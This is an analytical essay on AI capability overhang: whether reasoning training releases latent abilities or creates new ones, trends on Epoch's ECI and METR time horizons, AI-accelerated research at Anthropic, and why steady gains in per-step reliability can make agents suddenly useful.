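R is the average success rate, R₀ is its starting value and A is its ceiling. C_mid is the amount of computation needed to reach half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, training with ten times C_mid achieves 91% of the possible gain, and a hundred times achieves 99%. The researchers fitted the curve to the first half of a run that used 100,000 hours of chip time, and it closely predicted the second half.

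If reasoning training only releases abilities the base model already has, performance should level off at a ceiling. Khatri and colleagues found a ceiling, but the base model alone didn't determine its height. More precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, and a larger model raised it too. They measured average success, not coverage (the share of problems a model solves at least once in many attempts), so their curve doesn't show whether the model had run out of latent ability or the training method had stopped working. It also doesn't show what would happen if developers kept adding harder problems.

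### When a rare success counts as a capability

A program that types random characters would write a correct proof if given enough attempts. Yue and colleagues acknowledged this, but replied that their base models needed only 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is a practical number. That standard is sensible if a program can check the answers, but the model isn't much use if a person has to read a thousand solutions to find the good one.

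For the overhang debate, it makes more sense to ask whether a small amount of training could turn a rare success into a reliable one. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, a batch of 16 attempts has a 28% chance of including at least one success, so training will often have a success to reinforce. If the model succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, that chance falls to about one in 6,000. The first case is a latent capability in any useful sense, while the second is closer to something the model can't do, although a teacher or rewards for partial progress might change that.

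On long tasks, the same change can count as both releasing an old capability and creating a new one. A model that gets each of 100 steps right 90% of the time completes the whole task about once in 38,000 attempts. If training raises its accuracy to 99% per step, it succeeds 37% of the time. It hasn't learned any new steps, but it can now do a task it almost never completed before.

### What each answer predicts

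If reasoning training only releases existing ability, it should bring a one-time gain up to the base model's limit, and further gains should require a better base model. But developers may be a long way from that limit. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the base model could solve 62% of the problems in 256 attempts, but training had raised its success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) only from 10% to 20%. Yue and colleagues tested six reinforcement-learning methods, and all left a similar gap of more than 40 points. Better methods could close such a gap gradually, or one very good method could close most of it at once.

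If training creates abilities, gains should continue as long as developers can supply more computation and suitable problems, and each new skill can become part of a more complex one. These gains could come quickly. According to Khatri and colleagues, the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, a version of R1 that DeepSeek trained without worked examples, took 100,000 hours of chip time, 3.75% as much computation as the model's original training. Two thousand chips could supply those hours in about two days.

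The evidence best fits a mixture of releasing old capabilities and creating new ones. Training should bring a quick early gain as solutions the model already finds become reliable, then slower growth as new combinations come within reach. Testers can estimate the early gain in advance by measuring pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Bansal and colleagues found that a base model's pass@k broadly predicted its results after reinforcement learning. But a model with a low pass@k won't necessarily stay weak. Qu's Gemma model failed all 150 test problems in 64 attempts each, and after training it solved them 48% of the time.

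## Whether reasoning models were a jump, a faster trend or both

Models released since o1 show both a one-time jump and a faster trend. One would expect a jump if reasoning training released abilities that models already had, and a faster trend if it created new ones. By mid-2026, the faster trend had added about three times as much as the jump.

### How much o1 gained

In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated o1's compute-equivalent gain over GPT-4o, the OpenAI model it was probably built from. Epoch plotted the test scores of OpenAI's GPT models against their training computation and fitted an S-shaped curve. It then found the computation at which the curve matched o1's score and divided that by GPT-4o's. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, the gain was about ninefold. Across other tests and pairs of models, including two versions of Anthropic's Claude, the estimates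 ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. The reasoning training itself probably added less than 20% to the training computation.

A gain of 10 is not exceptional, since most enhancements in the 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues were worth more than 5 and some more than 20. Reasoning training stood out for its breadth, whereas most of the survey's figures applied to one kind of task. Only about 10% of the tests in Epoch's collection showed essentially no improvement, and scores on most of the others rose by more than five percentage points. The exceptions included creative writing and guessing where a photograph was taken.

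The estimate has several weaknesses. Epoch had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from. It had few data points, and some models may have been trained on the test questions. The figure also combines the effects of better training and longer reasoning, because reasoning models write much more before they answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as much as its predecessor even with its extended reasoning switched off, and switching it on multiplied the output by another 10 to 20. Epoch attributed roughly half of the Claude gain to training and half to the longer reasoning. If the total gain is tenfold, each contributes a factor of about 3.

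The number of years a tenfold gain represents depends on the rate of progress. Aschenbrenner's figure for effective compute is 1 order of magnitude (OOM) a year, which makes the gain equal to one year of progress. His figure for training computation alone is 0.5 OOM a year, which makes it equal to two. The slower rate probably suits Epoch's method better, because later GPT models had better algorithms as well as more computation. A tenfold step along the curve therefore includes the benefit of both, and it took about two years.

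AI Impacts also subtracts the time since the previous value. OpenAI released the full version of o1 seven months after GPT-4o, which leaves a jump of between 5 and 17 months. Even a 100-fold gain would leave a jump of less than three and a half years. At 0.5 OOM a year, an enhancement would need a 10⁵⁰-fold gain to reach AI Impacts' hundred-year threshold for a large jump, so no conceivable enhancement would qualify.

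### Two measures that cover several years

A compute-equivalent gain compares two models, but finding a trend requires a measure that works for both weak and strong models. Few individual tests cover that range, because early models fail nearly every question and later ones answer nearly all of them correctly.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests into one score. The method estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each test together, so it can compare models that took different tests. Epoch fixed the scale by giving the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. A mathematics index that Epoch built in a similar way uses this formula for each question:

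chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly.

A one-point gain on such a scale doesn't always represent the same improvement. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has a scale of AI capability on which it does, the way one more degree Celsius always represents the same amount of warming. This is a serious problem for judging whether progress is linear or exponential, because stretching the scale can turn one into the other. It matters less for identifying a sudden jump, because smoothly stretching the scale can't create or remove a break.

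METR's time horizon measures AI ability by how long tasks take skilled people. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) records these times for a varied set of software and reasoning tasks and finds that they strongly predict whether a model will succeed. It then fits a curve of success against task length, and the time horizon is the length at which the model succeeds half the time. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that METR also publishes the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. That length is always much shorter and is a better guide to what someone can hand over without checking.

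Epoch's published data include both measures for several leading models:

| Model | Release | Reasoning model | ECI | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | No | 126.2 | 5 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | No | 130.0 | 19 minutes |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | Yes | 135.8 | 22 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, updated | October 2024 | No | 134.3 | 30 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | Yes | 142.7 | 39 minutes |
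| o3 | April 2025 | Yes | 147.1 | 91 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Yes | 150.0 | 137 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Yes | 150.0 | 289 minutes |

### Evidence for both

The most thorough test of the record is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026). It covers four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, the mathematics index, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fits eight kinds of curve to each, from a single straight line, the slowest, to a hyperbola, the fastest, which reaches infinity on a definite date. The six in between are a line with at most one bend, a pair of separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and four curves that steepen gradually.

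A flexible curve can fit old data well and still forecast badly, so Epoch tested each curve on later data. It fitted the curve to the models released up to a certain date, measured the error over the next six months, then moved the date forward by one model and repeated the test. The pair of separate lines forecast best across the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. The line for reasoning models started above the older line and rose two to three times as fast.

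A single straight line fit the WeirdML results best. WeirdML gives models only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and developers have directed little of their reinforcement learning at that situation. But the index covers only about a year before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

The result doesn't settle the exact shape of the trend. On any one measure, several of the steepening curves did nearly as well as the two lines. The two lines also had the advantage of models already sorted into reasoning and non-reasoning, which no forecaster had in early 2024.

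In September 2026 Epoch AI updated the ECI part of the study and found that the best reasoning models had gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for the best non-reasoning models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. On the day OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the trend line for reasoning models was at 137.3 and the line for non-reasoning models was at 132.6. At the non-reasoning models' pace, that gap of 4.7 points is about nine months of progress, well within the range implied by the compute-equivalent gain.

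The first reasoning models scored within or not far above the range expected from the older trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). When o1-mini was released in September 2024, Epoch's 90% range for the next record-setting non-reasoning model was about 127 to 138, and o1-mini scored 136.6. The full o1 scored 142.7 three months later, when the top of the range was about 139. Someone judging by the ECI would therefore have had good reason to wait until December before announcing a break in the trend.

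The reasoning line rises almost 8 points a year faster than the older one, so the steeper slope took about seven months to add as much as the initial jump. By June 2026 the reasoning line was about 18 points above where the older line would have been, with 4.7 of those points coming from the jump and the rest from the steeper slope. This assumes that non-reasoning models would have kept improving at 6 points a year, which nobody can check because Epoch counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model.

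The jump is much harder to see in the time horizons. The updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, had a longer horizon than o1-preview, and the full o1's horizon was a third longer than Sonnet's. In METR's original report, horizons doubled every seven months, and at that pace o1 was about a month early. The change came afterwards, when o3 more than doubled o1's horizon in four months. GPT-4o, whose horizon was 9 minutes, wasn't the best model available, so comparing o1 only with GPT-4o exaggerates the jump to more than a year of progress.

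### A break that came before o1

An earlier fit by Epoch AI, using data up to December 2025, is difficult to reconcile with this account. It put the acceleration in the ECI on 8 April 2024, five months before anyone could use o1. The rate rose from about 8 points a year to 15. The 90% range for the date ran from March 2023 to 19 August 2024, so even the latest date in the range came before the first reasoning model.

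Much of this probably comes from the method. Epoch required the two lines to meet at the break, so the fit could not show a sudden rise. If scores did jump in September 2024, the steeper line could reach the higher level only by starting earlier. This effect can be large. In the September 2026 update, Epoch did not force the lines to meet, and the reasoning line, extended backwards, crosses the other in early February 2024. A jump in September 2024 could therefore look like a bend that spring. The same kind of fit to METR's time horizons, where the jump is barely visible, put the break in October 2024.

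But non-reasoning models also seem to have sped up. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and almost a year later the best score was 126.5. Over the next twelve months the best non-reasoning score rose by 11 points, to 137.6 for GPT-4.5. GPT-4 may have been unusually good for its time, and its score is uncertain by several points in either direction. Some later models may also have learned from reasoning models. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* suggests that the non-reasoning version of xAI's Grok 3 may owe its strong mathematics results to training on their output. Neither possibility explains Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score, which in June 2024 was already 3.5 points above the record of four months earlier. Reasoning models probably account for most of the acceleration, but something else had begun to contribute before they arrived.

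### Why the line became steeper

A single event can explain a jump, but a faster trend needs a continuing source of gains. The best candidate for 2025 is the rapid growth of reinforcement learning from a tiny base. *The promise of reasoning models* estimates that DeepSeek spent only about $1 million on the reinforcement learning for R1. Leading companies often spent tens of millions on a model's initial training, so they could easily afford to multiply such a small budget by ten.

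OpenAI's o3 used ten times as much reasoning computation as o1, according to The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*, which reports on Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* from May 2025. o3 scored 4.4 points higher on the index. If each tenfold increase adds that much and one comes every four months, scores rise by about 13 points a year, close to the 14 that Epoch measured. The match is partly luck, since o3 may also have had a better base model.

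This growth could not last, because the reasoning stage would soon be as large as the largest complete training runs. In May 2025 it typically used between 10²³ and 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and those runs used over 10²⁶. With a tenfold increase every three to five months, it would catch up in 6 to 15 months, or by August 2026 at the latest. After that, a company could expand it only as fast as the rest of training, which Epoch estimated was growing about fourfold a year. At 4.4 points for each factor of ten, fourfold growth adds 2.6 points a year. If growth in reinforcement learning alone had made the line steeper, the line should have flattened noticeably during 2026.

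The gains from longer reasoning would fade in a similar way. A model gains a lot when it goes from writing a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands, but each further tenfold increase makes an answer about ten times as expensive. Cheaper chips and more efficient models can offset some of the added cost, but they can't repeat the first rise, when developers were starting from almost nothing.

The choice of tests also affects the slope. All three measures that sped up rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and developers have concentrated their reinforcement learning. The true acceleration across all kinds of work may be smaller. However, some evidence from Epoch's 2025 analysis suggests that the gains extend beyond these fields. Reasoning models also did better on AidanBench, which asks for original answers to open-ended questions, and o1 beat GPT-4.5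 there even though GPT-4.5 had a reputation for good writing. The focus on checkable work has no built-in end date, unlike the growth of a budget. The measured pace would slow if developers ran out of suitable problems with checkable answers, and the gains would spread if they learned to reward work that is harder to check.

### AI that helps with the research

The remaining explanation could make progress faster still. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether Anthropic's own models were speeding up its research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test results, computation, staff numbers and AI use.

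METR's best estimate is that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the team wouldn't be surprised by a speedup near 1.3 or 3 times. On the main measurement, Anthropic's version of the ECI, progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave speedups from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every company's models gave 1.4. That lower figure might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to tests less than its rivals do.

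Epoch's public scores for Anthropic's models give a rough check. They rose by 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then by 22 points a year, 1.7 times as fast, up to the release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. But no Anthropic model had beaten Fable 5 when Epoch collected its data at the start of September, and counting those extra months lowers the ratio to 1.3. An acceleration is visible without Anthropic's private data, but its size depends heavily on the end date.

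METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, and thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't fully check these judgments, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

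In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much more work researchers would have to do to double the pace of overall AI progress. If training computation keeps growing at its old pace, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally, doing this with the same experiments takes four (2²) to nine (3²) times as much work. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because the easier ideas are gone. Anthropic staff informally report that internal models speed them up about twelvefold.

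Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy them more computation for experiments. He uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computation^0.45

A company would need about seven times as much labour to triple progress through labour alone, but three times as much is enough if it also triples the computation for experiments. Allowing for this, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. His objection is compatible with METR's finding, which ruled out faster growth in the computation used for training models, not in the computation used for experiments.

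AI began speeding up research too late to explain the break in 2024. METR's baseline already includes the first year of reasoning models, so a doubling relative to it would be a second acceleration. This speedup is also the cause least likely to fade by itself, because better models would speed up research further unless new ideas become harder to find faster than AI can compensate. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year. If it does continue, latent capability would matter less to the overall pace, because developers would be building new capability faster.

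### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations and said it was a leap in finding weaknesses in software and writing code that exploits them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compares this claim with the public evidence.

The claim holds for exploits. The researchers combined about fifteen tests into a security version of the ECI, and Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead (90% range 3 to 13 months) of the line that earlier models had followed since early 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in the same month, was about three months ahead. Some observers had seen no difference between the two models, partly because they were looking at results from an earlier version of Mythos, and partly because both models scored near the maximum on several older tests, which hid a gap that showed up on newer, harder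 ones.

The gain in finding weaknesses is less clear. Across 21 large organisations, reports of serious vulnerabilities were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was also providing up to $100 million of free use for this purpose, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with a similar budget. The maintainers of curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, had already scanned it with other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in it and raised four false alarms.

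The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) called the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. *The AI Security Landscape*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, describes the leading models' capabilities as still on trend. A seven-month lead is noticeable in a field that moves this fast but small on a chart of several years, so the two descriptions conflict less than they seem to.

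Mythos is weaker evidence about capability overhang than o1, because its gains may come mostly from a larger model. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of its general abilities, speculates that Anthropic used about 10²⁷ operations to train it. That is roughly what the industry's long-run trend predicts, but it may be more than Anthropic's earlier models used. If it is, Anthropic caught up with the trend in one step, and its later models should improve more slowly. The general index provides some evidence that the lead was temporary, since Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June on the same day as the next version of Mythos, scored within one point of Epoch's line.

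### The trends in late 2026

The slowdown expected from the growth of reinforcement learning had not clearly appeared by September 2026. The record rose from 155.1 in December 2025 to 162.5 in June, slightly faster than the trend. No model beat that in July or August, and by mid-August the record was two points below Epoch's trend line. This pause is normal, since more than three months passed after o1 before another model set a record, and the slope of the line did not change.

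These scores could mean that reinforcement learning had more room to grow than Epoch expected in 2025, or that its contribution shrank while AI help with research took its place. Either would keep scores rising at about the same rate, so the index can't show which happened.

The time horizon has risen faster than METR first estimated. In January 2026 METR increased the number of very long tasks in its test set, those that take a person at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. Among recent models, horizons on the new set doubled about every 3.5 months, according to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, or grew by a factor of about 10 a year, up from 3.3 at the original pace. The post also plots a scenario in which the doubling time returns to seven months by the end of 2026.

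If the faster pace continued from Claude Opus 4.5's 289 minutes in November 2025, the horizon would reach about 50 hours a year later, more than a full working week. METR would struggle to confirm that with 31 long tasks. Its uncertainty range for Opus 4.5 already ran from under two hours to more than twenty.

Epoch's data end before GPT-6 Astra and the latest Claude models. Its trend line reaches 168.8 in the first week of December 2026, and the 90% range for a model that sets a new record then is 165 to 175. At the old pace of non-reasoning models, the best score would be about 147 by then. A new record below 165 would be the first good evidence on this index that the faster trend has started to slow.

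## Why steady gains in capability can still change usefulness abruptly

A model can improve steadily for years and then suddenly become useful for a job, because many jobs are worth little until nearly every part is done right. A new enhancement can also make a model suddenly useful, even if it adds only a modest amount to the model's general ability.

### A task with a hundred steps

Suppose an agent has to complete 100 steps in a row, and a single mistake ruins the task. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, the agent's chance of finishing is p¹⁰⁰.

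| Accuracy per step | Mistakes per 1,000 steps | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 10 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 90% |

If an agent must complete 100 steps without error, and errors are independent, raising its success rate per step from 95% to 99% increases its chance of finishing the task from under 1% to about 37%.

Now suppose the error rate starts at 5% and halves every year. The agent finishes 0.6% of its tasks in the first year, then 8%, 28%, 53%, 73% and 86%. Although the error rate falls steadily, most of the gain in finished tasks comes within about three years.

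People's decisions about whether to use the agent can change even faster. If checking its work takes 30% as long as doing the task yourself, and you have to do the whole task when the agent fails, delegating saves time only if the agent succeeds in more than 30% of attempts. In this example, delegating wastes time for three years, then saves nearly a quarter of the work in the fourth.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the formula round to find how long a task an agent can complete. If H is the number of steps at which its chance of success falls to s, then

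H = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. Raising its accuracy to 99.5% doubles the length of task it can complete with the same chance of success, to 138 steps. An agent's time horizon can therefore keep doubling while its scores on short questions barely change.

### Why real agents don't follow the formula

The formula assumes that an agent's accuracy stays constant and that it never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues made these assumptions only for illustration, then tested how accuracy changes over a long task. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as new words came up. This required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first word, but even the best, with 32 billion weights, had less than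 a 50% chance of reaching the fifteenth without a mistake.

Accuracy fell as the task went on, partly because the models were reading their own earlier mistakes. When the researchers edited the record to include more wrong totals, the models made more mistakes later. Larger models coped better with a long record, but errors in it still affected them, though not reasoning models.

Reasoning also let models do many more steps in a single reply. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, couldn't manage even four additions at the required accuracy of 80%, while its reasoning version, R1, managed over 100. GPT-5 managed 2,176, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. Part of the gain from reasoning came from writing out the work, since chain-of-thought prompting also helped ordinary models considerably. Adding numbers is much simpler than most jobs, but the experiment shows how one kind of enhancement can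 suddenly let models complete much longer tasks.

Agents can also recover from mistakes. If an agent gets 95% of steps right but finds and fixes nine out of ten of its mistakes, only 0.5% of its steps end up wrong. It then finishes 61% of the 100-step tasks, up from 0.6%. Learning to check its work could make an agent much more useful even if it got no better at the individual steps. Aschenbrenner hoped that a little reinforcement learning would teach this skill, but the agents in *OSWorld 2.0* still spent very little effort fixing their mistakes.

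A scaffold can help by dividing up the work. An agent that makes one mistake in every 100,000 steps has less than a 0.005% chance of completing a million without one. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a run of that length with no mistakes. The researchers split the task into the smallest possible steps so that an agent could concentrate on one at a time. Most office work is harder to divide this way.

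Mistakes also tend to come in clusters. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes a test in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it went badly off course and rarely recovered. Chen and colleagues concluded that treating errors as independent is a useful starting assumption but not an established law, and that nobody can yet reliably predict what triggers these breakdowns.

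When errors cluster in a few runs, average accuracy per step can be a very misleading guide to how many tasks an agent finishes. An agent might work perfectly in nine runs out of ten and get half its steps wrong in the tenth. It would average 95% per step, like the first agent in the table, but finish 90% of its tasks. For this agent, preventing the bad runs matters much more than making ordinary steps slightly more accurate.

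### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have similarly argued over whether larger models gain new abilities suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* defined an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On one arithmetic test, for example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion weights, then did much better.

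*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that pass-or-fail scoring had created most of these jumps. Every digit of an answer must be right for it to pass, just as every step of a task must be right for the task to succeed. For a five-digit answer, raising the accuracy per digit from 50% to 80% to 95% raises the score from 3% to 33% to 77%. The average number of wrong digits falls more gradually, from 2.5 to 1 to 0.25.

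They tested this on multiplication and addition with models from the GPT-3 family. When they measured how far each answer was from the correct one, the sudden jump became a smooth improvement. When they kept the pass-or-fail score but asked many more questions, even the small models did better than chance. They also examined claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the claimed abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One required an exact match, and the other gave credit on a multiple-choice question only if the model rated the correct option most likely.

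The 2022 paper had already warned that exact-match scoring could hide gradual improvement. But it described this as only a partial explanation, partly because jumps also appeared on tests where the model only had to choose a category. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that scoring a choice as right or wrong is also all-or-nothing. The jumps they examined in Google's LaMDA models on multiple-choice tests disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the correct answer.

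Later studies found jumps that survived this change. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) applied the Brier score to two large collections of exam questions and found that performance still began to improve only after the model's error in predicting text fell below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared addition models trained from different random starting points. The models' results fell into separate clusters under both pass-or-fail scoring and a continuous measure of error. Scoring therefore explains many apparent jumps, but probably not all.

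*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, discusses whether an ability should still count as emergent if a finer measure shows it improving smoothly. The finer measure is better for forecasting because it can give warning while the pass rate is still near zero. But an account number with nine of its ten digits correct is useless for a bank transfer. So pass-or-fail scoring can exaggerate how suddenly a model improved and still show accurately how suddenly it became useful.

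### Fifty years of computer chess

Chess has a long record of steady improvement and a clear point at which programs overtook people. Players and programs receive Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference in strength. If a program's rating is d points above a person's, then

program's expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half, so equal players should each score 50%.

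AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the first complete chess program, from 1957, at about 800 points, the level of a human beginner. In 2006 the program Rybka reached 2,902, above the highest rating any person had achieved. The rise averaged about 43 points a year. At that pace, a player of constant strength would go from an expected score of 75% against the best program to 25% in about nine years.

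Chess programs kept improving at about the same pace after they overtook people. The top rating reached 3,558 by July 2020, after rising about 47 points a year. These figures are approximate because the early ratings are uncertain and the later ones come from games between programs. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* identifies one notable jump in the later record, a 2008 gain equal to four years of progress, and attributes part of it to faster computers.

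Game-playing programs overtook each player fairly quickly, but took half a century to get from beginners to the world champion. Jobs may follow the same pattern. A person drafting an email can tolerate more mistakes than one paying invoices, so total use of agents can grow gradually even if agents take over each kind of work quickly. If every employer needed the same level of reliability, demand would instead surge when models reached it.

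### The predicted "sonic boom"

Aschenbrenner gave a different reason to expect a jump in economic value. Using the half-finished agents that came before his drop-in remote worker would take a lot of tedious work, because companies would need to change how people worked and build software around each agent's limitations. The finished agent could use a company's existing programs and messages, so it would be much easier to adopt. If it arrived before companies had made full use of its predecessors, the gain in economic value could be "somewhat discontinuous". In the web edition of *Situational Awareness*, he expects this "sonic boom", while in the PDF edition he says only that it might happen.

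The size of the jump in usefulness depends on how quickly companies adopt the earlier agents. Suppose a company needs three years to reorganise around a half-finished agent, but a drop-in worker arrives after two and takes three months to install. Most of the benefit then arrives within those three months. If reorganising took only one year, the company would already have much of the benefit when the drop-in worker arrived, so the new agent would add less. A cruder agent therefore prevents a jump only if companies use it, which is Christiano's argument about overhangs applied to customers instead of developers.

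The prediction also assumes that a drop-in worker would be easy to adopt. According to Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, other finance chiefs at a January 2026 meeting in Davos believed AI was inevitable, but said that using it depended on good returns, clean data and simpler systems (Estrada, 2026, *There's a 'mismatch' between AI's abilities and the value companies are capturing*). With an agent that works with existing software, a company might avoid rebuilding some of its systems, but it would still have to decide what the agent may see and do, and whether it is worth the money.

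### How large is the adoption gap?

OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (January 2026) says that AI tools can already do much more than typical users ask of them. It estimates how deeply people use ChatGPT by counting reasoning tokens. Among subscribers to the $20-a-month plan, a user at the 95th percentile used seven times as many as the median user. The average OpenAI employee used 15 times as many.

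OpenAI also compared more than 70 countries and found that subscribers in the leading ones used three times as many reasoning tokens each as those in the lagging ones. Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest averages, ahead of many richer countries. But a $20 subscription takes a larger share of income in these three countries, so their subscribers may be unusually keen users, as OpenAI acknowledges.

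Some of the company's business customers also left features unused. Among active users of its paid service for large organisations, 19% had never tried data analysis, 14% had never used reasoning and 12% had never used search.

These figures are weak evidence of how much useful work people are missing. A heavy user may have harder problems or use the tool inefficiently. OpenAI calls its comparison an imperfect proxy because heavy users don't show the limit of what the tools can do. OpenAI also says the gap is growing, but comparing users at one point in time can't show that.

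Critics doubt that customers are the main problem. Ben Evans' *How will OpenAI compete?* describes talk of a gap as a way to avoid admitting that ChatGPT doesn't clearly meet a need for most people. Only 5% of its users paid, and 80% sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or under three a day. Evans thought that a better model might not help someone who can't think of anything to do with the current one, and that a chatbot may be the wrong product for many jobs.

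This criticism is compatible with a sudden jump in usefulness. If the product is the problem, a much better one could close the gap quickly, whereas if people mainly need training, the gap should close gradually as they learn. Evans expected much of the value to come from products that nobody had invented yet, and saw no particular reason why OpenAI would invent them.

heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* objects that heavier use doesn't prove higher productivity. People who never use data analysis may have no data to analyse, and OpenAI benefits when customers use its products more. OpenAI does cite a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies, in which people who used more advanced features reported saving more time. But this is a correlation based on workers' own estimates, and people with more suitable work may both use the features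 more and gain more from them. Osborne (2026), in *How countries can end the capability overhang*, went further than the evidence allows by writing that differences in use already bring real productivity gains. Osborne runs OpenAI's programme for governments.

### Uneven release in practice

OpenAI's revenue is a rough measure of overall demand for AI. According to Estrada, its annualised revenue was $2 billion in 2023, $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025. It roughly tripled each year, with no obvious break after o1 appeared in September 2024. However, one company's sales can't represent the whole economy, and they don't show whether AI increased customers' profits.

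The use of AI for coding has spread less evenly across countries than simpler uses. In OpenAI's comparison, people in Singapore sent more than three times as many coding messages each as people in a typical country. For finding information and making creative media, the leading countries were only 46% ahead. Programmers can test much of an agent's work automatically and undo its mistakes, so agents can be worth using for code before they are reliable enough for other jobs.

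A steady general trend can hide a change in usefulness. For example, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored no higher than GPT-5 on Epoch's general index, yet its release got many people excited about handing whole programming jobs to AI.

The clearest effects in 2026 were in technical work. In an October assessment, METR attributed most of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's model development to AI. Reports of serious software vulnerabilities also rose sharply after Claude Mythos Preview arrived, partly because Anthropic gave out free credits for the model.

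AI's economic value has therefore arrived unevenly. Some technical fields have changed rapidly, while most ChatGPT users use it only in shallow ways. This fits what Aschenbrenner expected of half-finished agents, but it doesn't test his prediction of a "sonic boom", a sudden jump in economic value, because companies don't yet have the drop-in AI worker that was supposed to cause it.
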